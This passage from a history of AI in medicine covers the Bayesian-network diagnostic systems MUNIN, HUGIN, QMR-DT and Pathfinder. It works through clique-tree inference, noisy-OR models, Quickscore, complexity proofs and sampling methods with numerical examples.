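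An expert can build the network one variable at a time, naming each new variable's direct causes and judging how strongly they affect it, without having to consider the rest of the network. Pearl argued that people find it much easier to name causes than to estimate probabilities. They may hesitate to estimate how likely one thing is given another, but they can usually say at once whether the two are related.

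This does not show that the experts' figures are accurate. The clinicians at Leeds had also estimated how likely each symptom was given a disease, and their figures still did worse than counts from patient records. Pearl's better answer to doubts about numbers was that a network needs far fewer of them, that they cannot contradict one another, and that rough estimates do not affect the independences built into the diagram. Only working systems could show whether rough numbers were good enough for diagnosis.

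Pearl had only partly answered the objection that probability required impossible amounts of computing. He called the difficulties of the giant joint table "merely mathematical fiction", because nobody needs to write the table down when most things are not directly connected. He had proved this for singly connected networks, which have no loops, but few medical problems fit that form. Influenza and a cold can each cause both a fever and a cough, and these four variables already form a loop. A fever also has many possible causes, so a table of its probability under every combination of them would be enormous unless the causes combined in some simple way. Pearl suggested standard patterns that need about one number for each cause, such as one in which any cause is likely to trigger the effect by itself. By 1986 he had a sound language for probabilistic expert systems and a fast method for the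 simplest networks, but no fast method for networks with many loops.

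## MUNIN and exact inference in networks with loops

A group at Aalborg University in Denmark ran into the problem of loops while building MUNIN (Muscle and Nerve Inference Network), a program to help doctors with electromyography (EMG), which is used to diagnose muscle and nerve diseases from electrical signals. The European research programme ESPRIT began funding the work in 1986. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the aim was an assistant for every stage of the examination, robust enough for clinical trials. The group wanted a single causal network to plan the tests, make and explain the diagnosis, and supply the report.

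### One muscle, 25 variables

The first network covered one muscle and had 25 variables. One variable, with 11 mutually exclusive states, represented the disease. Other variables also had many states, which kept the diagram compact but made the probability tables large. Frank Critchley, a statistician at the University of Warwick, counted 1,161 independent numbers in the tables. The variable for the muscle's force accounted for 270 of them.

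No specialist could realistically estimate so many figures one at a time. In *MUNIN*, Andreassen and colleagues (1987) made the task manageable by using models of how diseases damage nerves and muscles. For example, a model of how a muscle weakens as it loses nerve fibres can fill a whole table from a few settings. The network could also detect when a patient had a condition it did not cover.

The diagram contained loops, as realistic medical networks usually do, because a disease can change a muscle in several ways and two of those changes may affect the same measurement. The group was using Kim and Pearl's message passing, which is exact only in networks without loops. Van der Gaag (1989), in *Belief Networks in Plausible Reasoning*, describes how the group removed the loops by merging some variables into compound ones and deleting arrows that stood for weak influences. But merging made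 the tables larger, and each deleted arrow removed something the doctors had said was true.

### Turning a loop into a tree

Two statisticians, Steffen Lauritzen at Aalborg and David Spiegelhalter in Cambridge, found a method that leaves the medicine alone. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, pass messages between groups of variables, which can form a tree even when the variables themselves do not. Their example was an eight-variable network for a chest clinic. A cut-down version with five variables and invented numbers is enough to show every step. Smoking can make a patient breathless by two routes:

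smoking → cancer → blocked airway → breathlessness

smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness

| Variable | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | none | 50% |
| Cancer | smoker | 10% |
| | non-smoker | 2% |
| Bronchitis | smoker | 60% |
| | non-smoker | 20% |
| Blocked airway | cancer | 50% |
| | no cancer | 10% |
| Breathless | blocked airway and bronchitis | 90% |
| | blocked airway only | 80% |
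| | bronchitis only | 60% |
| | neither | 10% |

The program first rebuilds the diagram, which it has to do only once:

1. It draws a line between any two parents of the same variable that are not already joined. Here it joins blocked airway to bronchitis, because the table for breathlessness involves both of them together. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter called this marrying the parents, and the result the moral graph.
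2. It drops the direction of the arrows. The tables still contain that information.
3. It looks for rings of four or more variables with no shortcut across them. Smoking, cancer, blocked airway and bronchitis form one. A line between cancer and bronchitis cuts it into two triangles, which is why this step has the name triangulation. A line between smoking and blocked airway would have done just as well.
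4. It lists the cliques, which are the largest groups in which every variable is joined to every other.
5. It links the cliques into a tree, in such a way that if two cliques share a variable, every clique on the path between them contains it too.

The five variables give three cliques in a row:

(smoking, cancer, bronchitis) — (cancer, blocked airway, bronchitis) — (blocked airway, bronchitis, breathlessness)

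Each of the original tables goes to a clique that contains all its variables. The smoking clique takes the tables for smoking, cancer and bronchitis, and multiplies them together. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and bronchitis | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Cancer only | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Bronchitis only | 270 | 98 | 368 |
| Neither | 180 | 392 | 572 |

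Of 1,000 patients, 60 have cancer and 400 have bronchitis. If the two were independent, 24 patients would have both, but smoking causes both, so 32 do. Pearl's messages describe one variable at a time, so they would lose this dependence. A message between cliques has a number for every combination of values of the variables they share, so it can preserve the dependence.

Now suppose a patient is breathless. The breathlessness clique sends the middle clique the probability of this for each combination of blocked airway and bronchitis, which is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The middle clique works out what this implies for each combination of cancer and bronchitis. A patient with both diseases has a 50% chance of a blocked airway, so the probability of breathlessness is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. It is 0.45 with cancer only, 0.63 with bronchitis only and 0.17 with neither. The smoking clique multiplies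 these into its last column:

32 × 0.75 + 28 × 0.45 + 368 × 0.63 + 572 × 0.17 = 24 + 12.6 + 231.8 + 97.2 = 365.7

So about 366 of the 1,000 patients are breathless, and 36.6 of those have cancer. The probability of cancer rises from 6% to 10%, of bronchitis from 40% to 70%, and of smoking from 50% to 63%.

Messages then go back the other way. The smoking clique sends the middle clique its original 32, 28, 368 and 572, leaving out what it has just received, as in Pearl's method. The probability of a blocked airway rises from 12% to 29%. One pass towards a chosen clique and one pass away from it update every variable. The results exactly match those from the full joint distribution, which the program never constructs.

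### What the cliques cost

With five variables the reduction is small, because three tables of eight entries replace one of 32. The eight-variable clinic network has six cliques, whose tables have 40 entries in total, compared with 256 for the joint distribution. If thirty yes-or-no variables form a chain of three-variable cliques, the tables have 224 entries, compared with more than a billion for the joint distribution.

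Adding a variable to the end of such a chain adds eight entries, but adding one to an existing clique doubles the size of its table. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of cliques but exponentially with the size of the largest one. Tables also grow with the number of states per variable. Four yes-or-no variables need 16 entries, while four variables with ten states each need 10,000.

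The size of the cliques depends on which lines the program adds in step 3. Van der Gaag describes the quick procedure that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter borrowed from graph theory. The program numbers the variables one at a time, always choosing the one with the most neighbours already numbered. It then works back from the last variable to the first and, for each one, joins any two lower-numbered neighbours that are not yet joined. In the example, starting from smoking, this adds only the line between cancer and bronchitis. The procedure does not always find the best lines, and finding lines that are certain to be the best is an extremely hard problem.

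The later MUNIN networks show how little the number of variables says about the cost. Aalborg University's collection of test networks includes three large subsets of MUNIN:

| Variables | Entries in all clique tables |
|---|---|
| 1,003 | 2,049,942 |
| 1,041 | 8,860,074 |
| 1,045 | 3,077,688 |

The network with 1,041 variables needs almost three times as many entries as the one with 1,045. A computer that handled a million entries a second would take about nine seconds to go through the 1,041-variable network's tables once. The number of entries in the joint distribution for any of the three networks would be more than 300 digits long.

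### The statisticians' discussion

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter presented their method to the Royal Statistical Society, which printed about thirty pages of discussion after the paper. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, opened the discussion by agreeing with them that the best argument for probability would be to show that it could be made to work. The quarrel of 1985 had been about whether probability was adequate in principle, but most of the discussants asked where the probabilities came from, whether the independence assumptions were true and how far the method could be extended.

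Cheeseman, who in 1985 had wanted to build expert systems directly from data, asked whether MUNIN's expert could know all those probabilities. In his experience a program needed at least ten cases for each number it learned, so learning the 270 numbers for muscle force would take about 3,000 patients. He also said that experts tend to rely too heavily on recent cases. He acknowledged that the expert might be drawing on anatomy and physiology instead, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter replied that this was largely what had happened. Critchley worried about false precision. He expected full-sized networks to need 100,000 or a million numbers, and asked, "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?"

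Statisticians could offer a method that AI researchers had mostly lacked, a way for networks to learn their probabilities from data. Philip Dawid, of University College London, had been working on this with Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter. The method treats an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary patients and adds real patients to them. Suppose an expert says that 60% of smokers at the clinic have bronchitis, and this opinion counts as ten patients, six of whom have it. If three of the next ten smokers have bronchitis, the figure becomes nine out of twenty, or 45%. After a thousand smokers, the expert's estimate has little effect. A clinic could therefore start with opinions and gradually come to rely on its own records, although the calculation is more complicated when some of a patient's findings are missing.

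Ian Pratt, of the University of Manchester, used the clinic example to attack the independence assumptions. The network treats cancer and bronchitis as independent once the doctor knows that a patient smokes. But a smoker with cancer is more likely to be a heavy smoker, and heavy smokers are more likely to have bronchitis, so the two are still related. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter accepted this. They said they claimed only that a network's predictions followed from assumptions anyone could inspect, not that the network was true. If the predictions failed, the designers could divide smokers into light and heavy, add a line or revise a probability. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who worked on rivals to probability, thought it incautious to assume that two things were independent just because the expert had not yet connected them.

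The method also left the argument with belief functions unsettled. Dempster and his colleague Russell Almond had independently developed a very similar scheme for belief functions, and Shafer and Prakash Shenoy wrote that the structure of independence mattered more than the numbers or the rules for combining them. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that their tools could handle other measures of uncertainty. But their method did remove the objection that exact probability was always too slow for networks with loops.

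Some of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method was older than they had realised. Alun Thomas, a mathematical geneticist, objected that geneticists had for years used "peeling" to calculate probabilities on family trees full of intermarriage. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter apologised for their "inadequate background research". Pearl asked whether the method was simply his own message passing applied to a tree of cliques. They replied that this was roughly right for a single piece of evidence, but that several pieces needed a pass in each direction, and so a tree without arrows. In *Probability Propagation*, Shafer and Shenoy (1990) said their own basic algorithms went no further than those of Pearl, the geneticists, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter.

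Pearl thought the paper mattered to both fields. Researchers who defended probability in AI had been in an awkward position, because they said it was about the structure of reasoning while statistics textbooks contained hardly any diagrams of how variables are related. Now two statisticians had supplied a theory of such diagrams and a working algorithm. Adrian Smith, of the University of Nottingham, saw a benefit for statisticians, who he thought had been in danger of losing expert systems altogether. The authors noted that only about half of the discussants would have called themselves statisticians. Several of them stayed with the subject, and Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) reviewed it for a statistics journal in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, using a real medical network.

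Others asked what would happen when the cliques were large. Greg Cooper had proved in 1987 that exact inference is hard in general, so no algorithm was likely to be fast on every network. Henrion pointed out that MUNIN's largest clique had only four variables because the network treated its diseases as alternatives. In general medicine a patient may have several diseases, so each needs its own variable. He cited QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1, in which some findings have as many as 150 possible causes. Marrying all 150 causes would produce a table with 2¹⁵¹ entries.

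Kelly suggested two approximate methods for such cases. One was to run many random simulations of the network and count the results, as Pearl had proposed. The other was to send messages round the loops anyway. Pearl had warned that the messages might never settle, but Kelly said that similar approximations had often been very successful in statistical physics and in models of communication networks. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that it was fruitless to look for one technique that would handle everything.

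### HUGIN

The Aalborg group simplified the algorithm while turning it into software. The original version reordered the cliques whenever evidence arrived. Finn Jensen, who worked on MUNIN, showed in the discussion that the program could instead build and keep a single tree, which he called a junction tree. Any clique can then collect the evidence from all the others and distribute the result. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter wrote that this work had clarified and simplified their suggestions.

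Andersen, Olesen and colleagues (1989) presented the HUGIN software at that year's IJCAI. (Hugin and Munin are the two ravens of the Norse god Odin.) The user draws a network of nodes and arrows on the screen and enters a probability table for each variable. HUGIN then constructs the junction tree automatically. It accepts any Bayesian network, with or without loops. The paper works through a problem in genetic breeding and then describes MUNIN as a real application.

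EMYCIN had made it easier to build expert systems with certainty factors, and HUGIN did the same for Bayesian networks. A specialist in muscles or livestock could now build a probabilistic expert system without knowing anything about triangulation. This probably did more to spread the method than MUNIN did. CORDIS reports a substantial improvement in speed during the second phase of the EMG project, and lists HUGIN as a product on the market.

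The company, HUGIN EXPERT A/S, is still in business. *Owners, management and financials*, on companydata.dk, lists seven employees in 2026 and gives the founding date as 1 September 1990. Jensen (2016), in a history of computer science at Aalborg, dates Hugin to 1989 and lists it as the department's first spin-out company.

### MUNIN against the specialists

MUNIN grew from a model of one muscle to a network of about a thousand variables. One revision gave separate diagnoses to diseases that the group had lumped together as diffuse neuropathy. It also took into account that carpal tunnel syndrome in one wrist makes it more likely in the other.

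*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN* compared the program with practising electromyographers. For some patients, the specialists tried to agree on a diagnosis through discussion and also judged MUNIN's performance. For another 19, the evaluators compared MUNIN's diagnosis with a "silver standard", the diagnosis of the expert who had supplied the case. The specialists concluded that "MUNIN performed at the same level as an experienced neurophysiologist". They noted that it handled conflicting findings well and could diagnose patients with more than one disease.

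This is good evidence that probabilities derived largely from physiology could support expert-level diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because the standard was specialists' opinion. In the Leeds trial, researchers had checked most diagnoses against what the surgeon found.

Diagnosing several diseases at once still required a lot of computation, as Henrion had predicted. Olesen and Andreassen (1996), in *A heuristic method for diagnosing multiple diseases in complex medical domains*, divided the network into smaller parts and had the program consider only plausible diagnoses as it moved on to more complex combinations. They reported a MUNIN case of a patient with three diseases. Suojanen, Andreassen and Olesen (2001), in *A method for diagnosing multiple diseases in MUNIN*, were still working on the problem fifteen years after the project began. MUNIN seems never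 to have entered routine use in hospitals, but the project's software for building networks did reach customers.

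## QMR-DT: rebuilding a rule-of-thumb diagnostic system on probability

Internal medicine covers several hundred diseases, while MUNIN covered only those of the nerves and muscles, and a patient in internal medicine often has more than one disease. A group at the University of Pittsburgh had already built INTERNIST-1, a program that used hand-assigned scores to diagnose diseases across the whole field. In the late 1980s, researchers at Stanford and Pittsburgh turned those scores into a Bayesian network so that they could compare the two approaches on the same patients and see whether probabilistic methods would work on a problem of this size.

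### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

Jack Myers, a prominent clinician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, developed INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s. Myers and his medical students profiled major diseases one at a time, listing the findings that can occur with each. By 1982 this work had taken 15 person-years and produced more than 500 profiles, which together used about 3,550 findings.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe the three numbers behind the scores. The evoking strength is how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should consider the disease as its explanation. The frequency is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The import belongs to the finding alone, and is how badly it needs explaining in any patient. The program converted each number into points:

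| Number on the scale | Evoking strength: points gained if the finding is present | Frequency: points lost if the finding is absent | Import: points lost if the disease does not explain the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a history of alcoholism has an evoking strength of 2, jaundice 1, and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin 2. If a patient has all three, the disease scores 24 points. Fever has a frequency of 4, so its absence lowers the score by 15. One unexplained finding with an import of 2 lowers it by another 6, to 3.

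The program judged the leading disease's total only against the totals of its competitors. Two diseases were competitors if one could explain every finding that the other could. Once the leader was 90 points ahead, the program accepted it, removed the findings it explained, and started again on the rest. This let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient.

Miller and his colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, which had 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the patients' doctors got 28, and the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases got 35. The developers judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. They also noticed that it counted related findings twice. For example, a patient with high conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually has bilirubin in the urine too, but the program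 added points for each.

In 1985 the knowledge base became part of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a successor program for personal computers. A doctor could use QMR as an electronic textbook or to get a list of likely diagnoses.

### Points that counted the prior twice

Horvitz and Heckerman traced INTERNIST-1's version of MYCIN's mistake to the evoking strengths. Experts who assigned these strengths were in effect estimating a posterior probability, and Pople had described the evoking strength as "somewhat analogous to a posterior probability". But the program added the strengths, which makes sense only if each measures how much a finding changes the belief in a disease.

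Two invented diseases show the difference. One is common, with a prior of 40%, and the other is rare, with a prior of 1%. Each has a pair of independent findings, either of which would raise its probability to 50%. An expert would give all four findings about the same evoking strength, so the two diseases would get the same score. But each finding for the common disease has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the pair raises its probability to 60%. Each finding for the rare disease has a likelihood ratio of 99, so the pair raises its probability to 99%. Adding the evoking strengths counted the common disease's prior twice, and that prior accounted for most of its 50%.

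### Turning scores into probabilities

*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes the converted system, QMR-DT. "DT" stands for "decision-theoretic" because the group planned to add utilities later so that the system could advise on tests and treatment. The version they built calculates only probabilities.

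The network has two layers, with 534 diseases in the upper one and 4,040 findings in the lower one. The 40,740 arrows run from diseases to findings, one for each entry in the INTERNIST-1 profiles. On average a disease has 76 findings and a finding has ten possible causes. No arrows connect diseases to each other or findings to each other, so the network treats diseases as independent of one another, and findings as independent once the diseases are known. The group knew that both assumptions were sometimes false. For instance, narrowing of the aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. They chose to start with a simple model, measure the results, and then correct the assumptions that mattered most.

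The probabilities came from three places:

1. The frequencies became the probabilities of each finding given each disease. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, gave a range for each step of the scale, and the group took the midpoints: 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985.
2. The imports helped to determine how often each finding occurs without any of the listed diseases. One of the doctors in the group estimated this for 44 findings, and the group fitted a straight line to the estimates. The fit was loose, with import accounting for about 41% of the variation.
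3. The priors, which INTERNIST-1 had never had, came from records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984. Asthma, angina and diabetes had the highest, at 2% each.

The group did not use the evoking strengths, which were experts' estimates of how strongly a finding points to a disease, because the network could calculate this with Bayes' rule.

### The noisy-OR

A finding with ten possible causes would normally need a table of 1,024 probabilities. The group avoided this by assuming a noisy-OR, one of the standard patterns that Pearl had suggested. Each disease that is present has its own independent chance of causing the finding, and the finding occurs if at least one does. The network also gives each finding a leak, a small chance of occurring when none of the listed diseases causes it, because of a false positive or a disease missing from the network.

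Shwe and colleagues use diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and cancer of the right colon as an example. Both can cause bleeding, and so a positive test for blood in the stool, by largely separate mechanisms. Suppose diverticulitis causes a positive test with probability 0.2 and cancer with probability 0.5, and the leak is 0.05. The test is negative only if every possible cause fails:

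| Diseases present | Probability that every cause fails | Probability of a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.95 | 5% |
| Diverticulitis only | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 24% |
| Cancer only | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 52.5% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 62% |

Three numbers are enough to fill the whole table, and a finding with 150 possible causes needs 151. The largest of the actual leaks is 0.153, for a rapid heartbeat. The leak for a blood culture that grows the bacterium of tularaemia, a rare infection, is less than one in ten million.

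The assumption fails when two diseases work through the same mechanism. Myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and an overactive parathyroid gland both weaken the muscles by raising blood calcium, so their effects are not independent. Shwe and colleagues accepted the noisy-OR as a first approximation in such cases.

### Quickscore

The noisy-OR made the network small enough to write down, but calculating with it was still difficult. Summing over every combination of the 534 diseases would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years, even at 100 billion multiplications a second. The junction tree method didn't help either, because findings with many possible causes make its cliques too large.

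Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, found a shortcut, which he named Quickscore. It starts from the fact that negative findings are easy. Suppose that 2% of patients have diverticulitis and 1% have colon cancer. The probability of a negative stool test is then a product with one factor for the leak and one for each disease:

0.95 × (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98) × (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) = 0.9415

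The first bracket covers two cases: the patient has diverticulitis but it does not cause a positive test, or the patient does not have diverticulitis. With 534 diseases, a product of 534 brackets replaces a sum over 2⁵³⁴ combinations. Each additional negative finding adds only one factor inside each bracket.

Positive findings are harder, because the probability that at least one cause succeeds does not split into a product. Quickscore rewrites it using negative findings. For one finding, the probability of a positive result is 1 − 0.9415, or 5.85%. For two findings, A and B:

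P(both positive) = 1 − P(A negative) − P(B negative) + P(both negative)

Each term on the right is a product that is easy to compute, but the number of terms doubles with every positive finding. Ten positive findings require 1,024 terms, and twenty require more than a million. To get a posterior, the program repeats the calculation with the disease fixed as present and divides the new result by the first. In the example, a positive test raises the probability of colon cancer from 1% to 9%.

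Heckerman's program could usually handle nine positive findings in under a minute on a Macintosh II. It finished a quarter of the cases in a library of 400 classic cases within 15 minutes each. Henrion (1991), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, reports a time of about ten minutes for twelve findings on a slightly later Macintosh. If the time doubles with each further finding, a case with 18 findings would take about eleven hours, and one with 51 about ten million years.

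### Why no method is fast on every network

Quickscore's limit came at least partly from the difficulty of the problem itself. In 1987 Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT group, proved that an inference method that was fast for every Bayesian network would also quickly solve a famous problem in logic that had no known fast solution. He published the proof in 1990 in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*.

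The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied at once. Each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "A or B or C" and "not A, or not B, or C", and each letter can be true or false. Cooper turned this into a network. Each letter becomes a variable that is true with probability one half. Each condition becomes a variable with arrows from its three letters, and a chain of further variables checks whether all the conditions hold. In this example, six of the eight ways of choosing A, B and C satisfy both conditions, so the last variable in the chain is true with probability 75%. In general, its probability is above zero exactly when some choice satisfies every condition. A fast way to calculate that probability for every network would therefore also solve the logic problem quickly. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard, and most computer scientists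 believed that no fast general method for them existed.

No variable in Cooper's network needs more than three parents, so inference can be hard even when the probability tables are small. Kwisthout and de Campos report in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that inference is still hard in two-layer networks whose lower variables are plain ORs of their parents, a structure much like QMR-DT's.

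An approximate answer would be enough for a doctor, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is NP-hard as well. Suppose a fast method could always estimate a posterior probability with an error of less than one half, which is barely better than guessing. Given Cooper's network and the evidence that all the conditions hold, the method could estimate the probability that A is true. If the estimate is above one half, the true probability cannot be zero, so some solution has A true. Otherwise the true probability cannot be one, so some solution has A false. Fixing A accordingly and repeating the step for each remaining letter would find a solution if one exists. The result also covers methods that use random numbers.

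Both proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network (unless the logic problem turns out to be easy), but not one that works for a particular network or kind of patient.

### Sampling

Dagum and Luby's argument depends on conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, it is easy to estimate an event's probability by running the network forwards at random many times and counting how often the event occurs. Ten thousand runs will usually give the probability to within about one percentage point, however large the network.

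Henrion's logic sampling, from the 1980s, extended this to evidence in the most direct way. The program chooses a value for each variable at random, causes before effects, using the probabilities in the tables. It discards every run that disagrees with what the doctor has observed and counts the rest. In the Holmes example, the neighbour calls on about 2% of days, so the program would keep only about 2 runs in 100. If Holmes has also heard the radio report, it would keep only about one in 400. Each extra finding reduces the number further, and with twenty findings there may be no runs left.

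In 1989 two pairs of researchers, Robert Fung and Kuo-Chu Chang, and Ross Shachter and Mark Peot, described likelihood weighting, which discards nothing. The program chooses only the unobserved variables at random, and weights each run by how probable the evidence would be if that run were true. Here is what to expect from 10,000 runs for a patient with a positive stool test:

| Diseases chosen | Runs | Weight of each run | Total weight |
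|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,702 | 0.05 | 485.1 |
| Diverticulitis only | 198 | 0.24 | 47.5 |
| Cancer only | 98 | 0.525 | 51.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 |

The runs with cancer have 52.7 of the total weight of 585.3, or 9%, which agrees with Quickscore.

Unlikely evidence still slows this method down, because the program chooses diseases by their priors, so most of the patients it simulates are healthy. Shwe and Cooper (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, measured the effect on a published case with five diseases and 51 positive findings. The joint probability of the findings and no disease was about 10⁻¹³⁰, compared with about 10⁻⁴⁴ for the findings and the best combinations of diseases that the program found. A single run that finds a good combination outweighs all the runs that don't, so the estimates are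 worthless until the program has found most of the good combinations.

The remedy is to choose likely diseases more often than their priors justify and reduce the weights to compensate. Shwe and Cooper had the program learn which diseases to favour from its own running estimates. They ran it for 16 hours on each of two hard cases and compared its probabilities for the twenty leading diseases with those from a 64-hour run. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.97, versus 0.14 and 0.54 without the learning step. The 64-hour run was also an estimate, since nobody could calculate the exact answer, but runs from different starting points gave similar results.

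Sampling also revealed a fault in the model. The most probable combinations contained about ten diseases, while the two patients had five and three. The network also gave one patient a 99% probability of primary pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the lungs with no known cause. Another condition had caused this patient's high pressure, and the network ranked the correct diagnosis, secondary pulmonary hypertension, 211th. Shwe and Cooper mainly blamed the missing arrows between diseases, since QMR itself had a link from the patient's narrowed heart valve to the correct diagnosis.

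Henrion tried a search instead. His program starts with no diseases and adds whichever one most improves the explanation of the findings. He proved that a disease which does not help at one point will not help after others are added, so the program can ignore it from then on. This result follows from explaining away. Unlike sampling, the search gives upper and lower bounds on each probability. It relies on a few small combinations of diseases accounting for most of the probability, and Shwe and Cooper's results suggest that this may not hold in the hardest cases.

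### QMR-DT against QMR

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared QMR-DT with QMR in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. They used teaching cases for doctors from *Scientific American Medicine*, and kept only patients with a single disease that both knowledge bases included. They developed their methods on 15 cases and saved the other 23 for the test, which averaged 18 positive and 20 negative findings each. They measured how high each program ranked the correct diagnosis, and also tested a simple Bayes model with the same probabilities as QMR-DT.

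| | QMR | QMR-DT | Simple Bayes model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top five | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top twenty | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Time per case | 5 to 20 seconds | 94 minutes on average | 3 seconds on average |

The differences in ranking between QMR-DT and each of the others were not statistically significant, but with only 23 cases the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Doctors would also normally have used QMR interactively, which might have improved its answers. Still, the group had replaced a scoring system refined over many years with probabilities from a five-step conversion table and hospital statistics, and the results were about as good, though not demonstrably better. The simple Bayes model did well partly because it assumes a single disease, and every patient in the test had just one.

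The priors hardly mattered here, although critics of probability had often complained about them. When the group gave every disease the same prior, the correct diagnosis came first in 10 cases instead of 12, which was not a significant difference. The leaks mattered much more. When the group gave every finding the same tiny leak, one correct diagnosis fell from first place to 352nd. A tiny leak means that a finding almost never occurs without a disease in the network causing it, so even trivial findings had to be explained by a disease.

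Heckerman's *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993) later tested diagnostic models on 20 harder cases, in which patients often had several diseases. The noisy-OR model came closest to the correct diagnoses, although its results still differed substantially from them. The simple Bayes model tended to underestimate the probabilities of diseases, while a third model, equivalent to MYCIN's formula for combining rules, tended to overestimate them.

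### What "tractable" meant in practice

Exact methods could handle MUNIN because each of its variables had few direct causes. In QMR-DT, the findings shared so many causes that no exact method could handle the typical patient, though Quickscore could handle patients with few positive findings. When Jaakkola and Jordan later used the network to test a new approximate method in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, they still described exact inference as infeasible for all but a small set of cases.

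Faster computers helped some methods much more than others. Middleton and colleagues pointed out that sampling runs are largely independent, so a machine with 64 processors would cut their 94 minutes to about a minute and a half. The same machine would let Quickscore handle only six more positive findings in the same time. An expert system's designer could also avoid long computations by choosing a field in which a patient has only one of the possible diseases at a time. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of diseases and findings, and a personal computer of 1990 could do it in seconds.

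## Pathfinder: a probabilistic expert system that worked

In the mid-1980s a group at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases. Pathologists almost always find only one disease in a lymph node, so this task avoids the problem that made exact inference impractical in QMR-DT. According to Heckerman, a member of the group, the main remaining criticism of probability was that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system.

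Shortliffe, who designed certainty factors and supervised Heckerman, had the same doubt. In his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), he recalls that AI researchers in medicine had given up on probability in the 1970s for practical reasons. The newer work on Bayesian networks bothered him because it was mostly theoretical. The Leeds program had worked, but on a much smaller problem. Shortliffe thought the practical concerns would stand until someone had built and validated a substantial system.

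### Building the program

When a surgeon removes a lymph node, a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope. Most pathologists deal with tissue from every part of the body, and they find lymph nodes especially hard to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists changed as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

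Bharat Nathwani, a specialist at the University of Southern California, came to Shortliffe's group with the idea for a program to help. Heckerman remembers the visit as being in 1984, but the group's papers date the project to 1983. Nathwani supplied the medical knowledge, and Heckerman and Horvitz were among those who built the program. It eventually covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 features.

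The user enters features one at a time, and Pathfinder lists the possible diseases with their probabilities. It can also recommend what to look for next. In one example, the user reports that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) fill more than 90% of the node, lie back to back and show prominent polarity. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. When the user reports that these are prominent, only one disease remains, the early phase of AIDS. Usually several diseases remain, and Pathfinder then leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, because the best choice depends on how the patient feels about the possible outcomes.

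The first version used logical rules that ignored uncertainty. It followed a fixed path through them, so it asked many irrelevant questions. The group considered using fuzzy logic for descriptions such as "rare Sternberg-Reed cells" (abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer). One expert used "rare" for one to five cells in four square centimetres of tissue, and another used it for one to ten. The group instead asked four specialists to agree on definitions, which they did not find difficult. The definitions removed much of the vagueness from this program, though they do not answer Zadeh's point about words such as "young".

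The second version used a simplified form of belief functions, and Nathwani was satisfied with it. The group expected the simple Bayes model to do worse because of its false assumptions. But they realised the numbers he had already given them could be interpreted as probabilities, so they switched to the simple Bayes model without telling him. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988) records his reaction after several cases: "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

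### Three methods with the same numbers

At the early UAI meetings, some researchers had argued that the choice of inference method made little difference in a large system. Heckerman tested this by giving three methods the same prior probabilities for 51 diseases and the same estimates, made by Nathwani, of how often each feature occurs in each disease.

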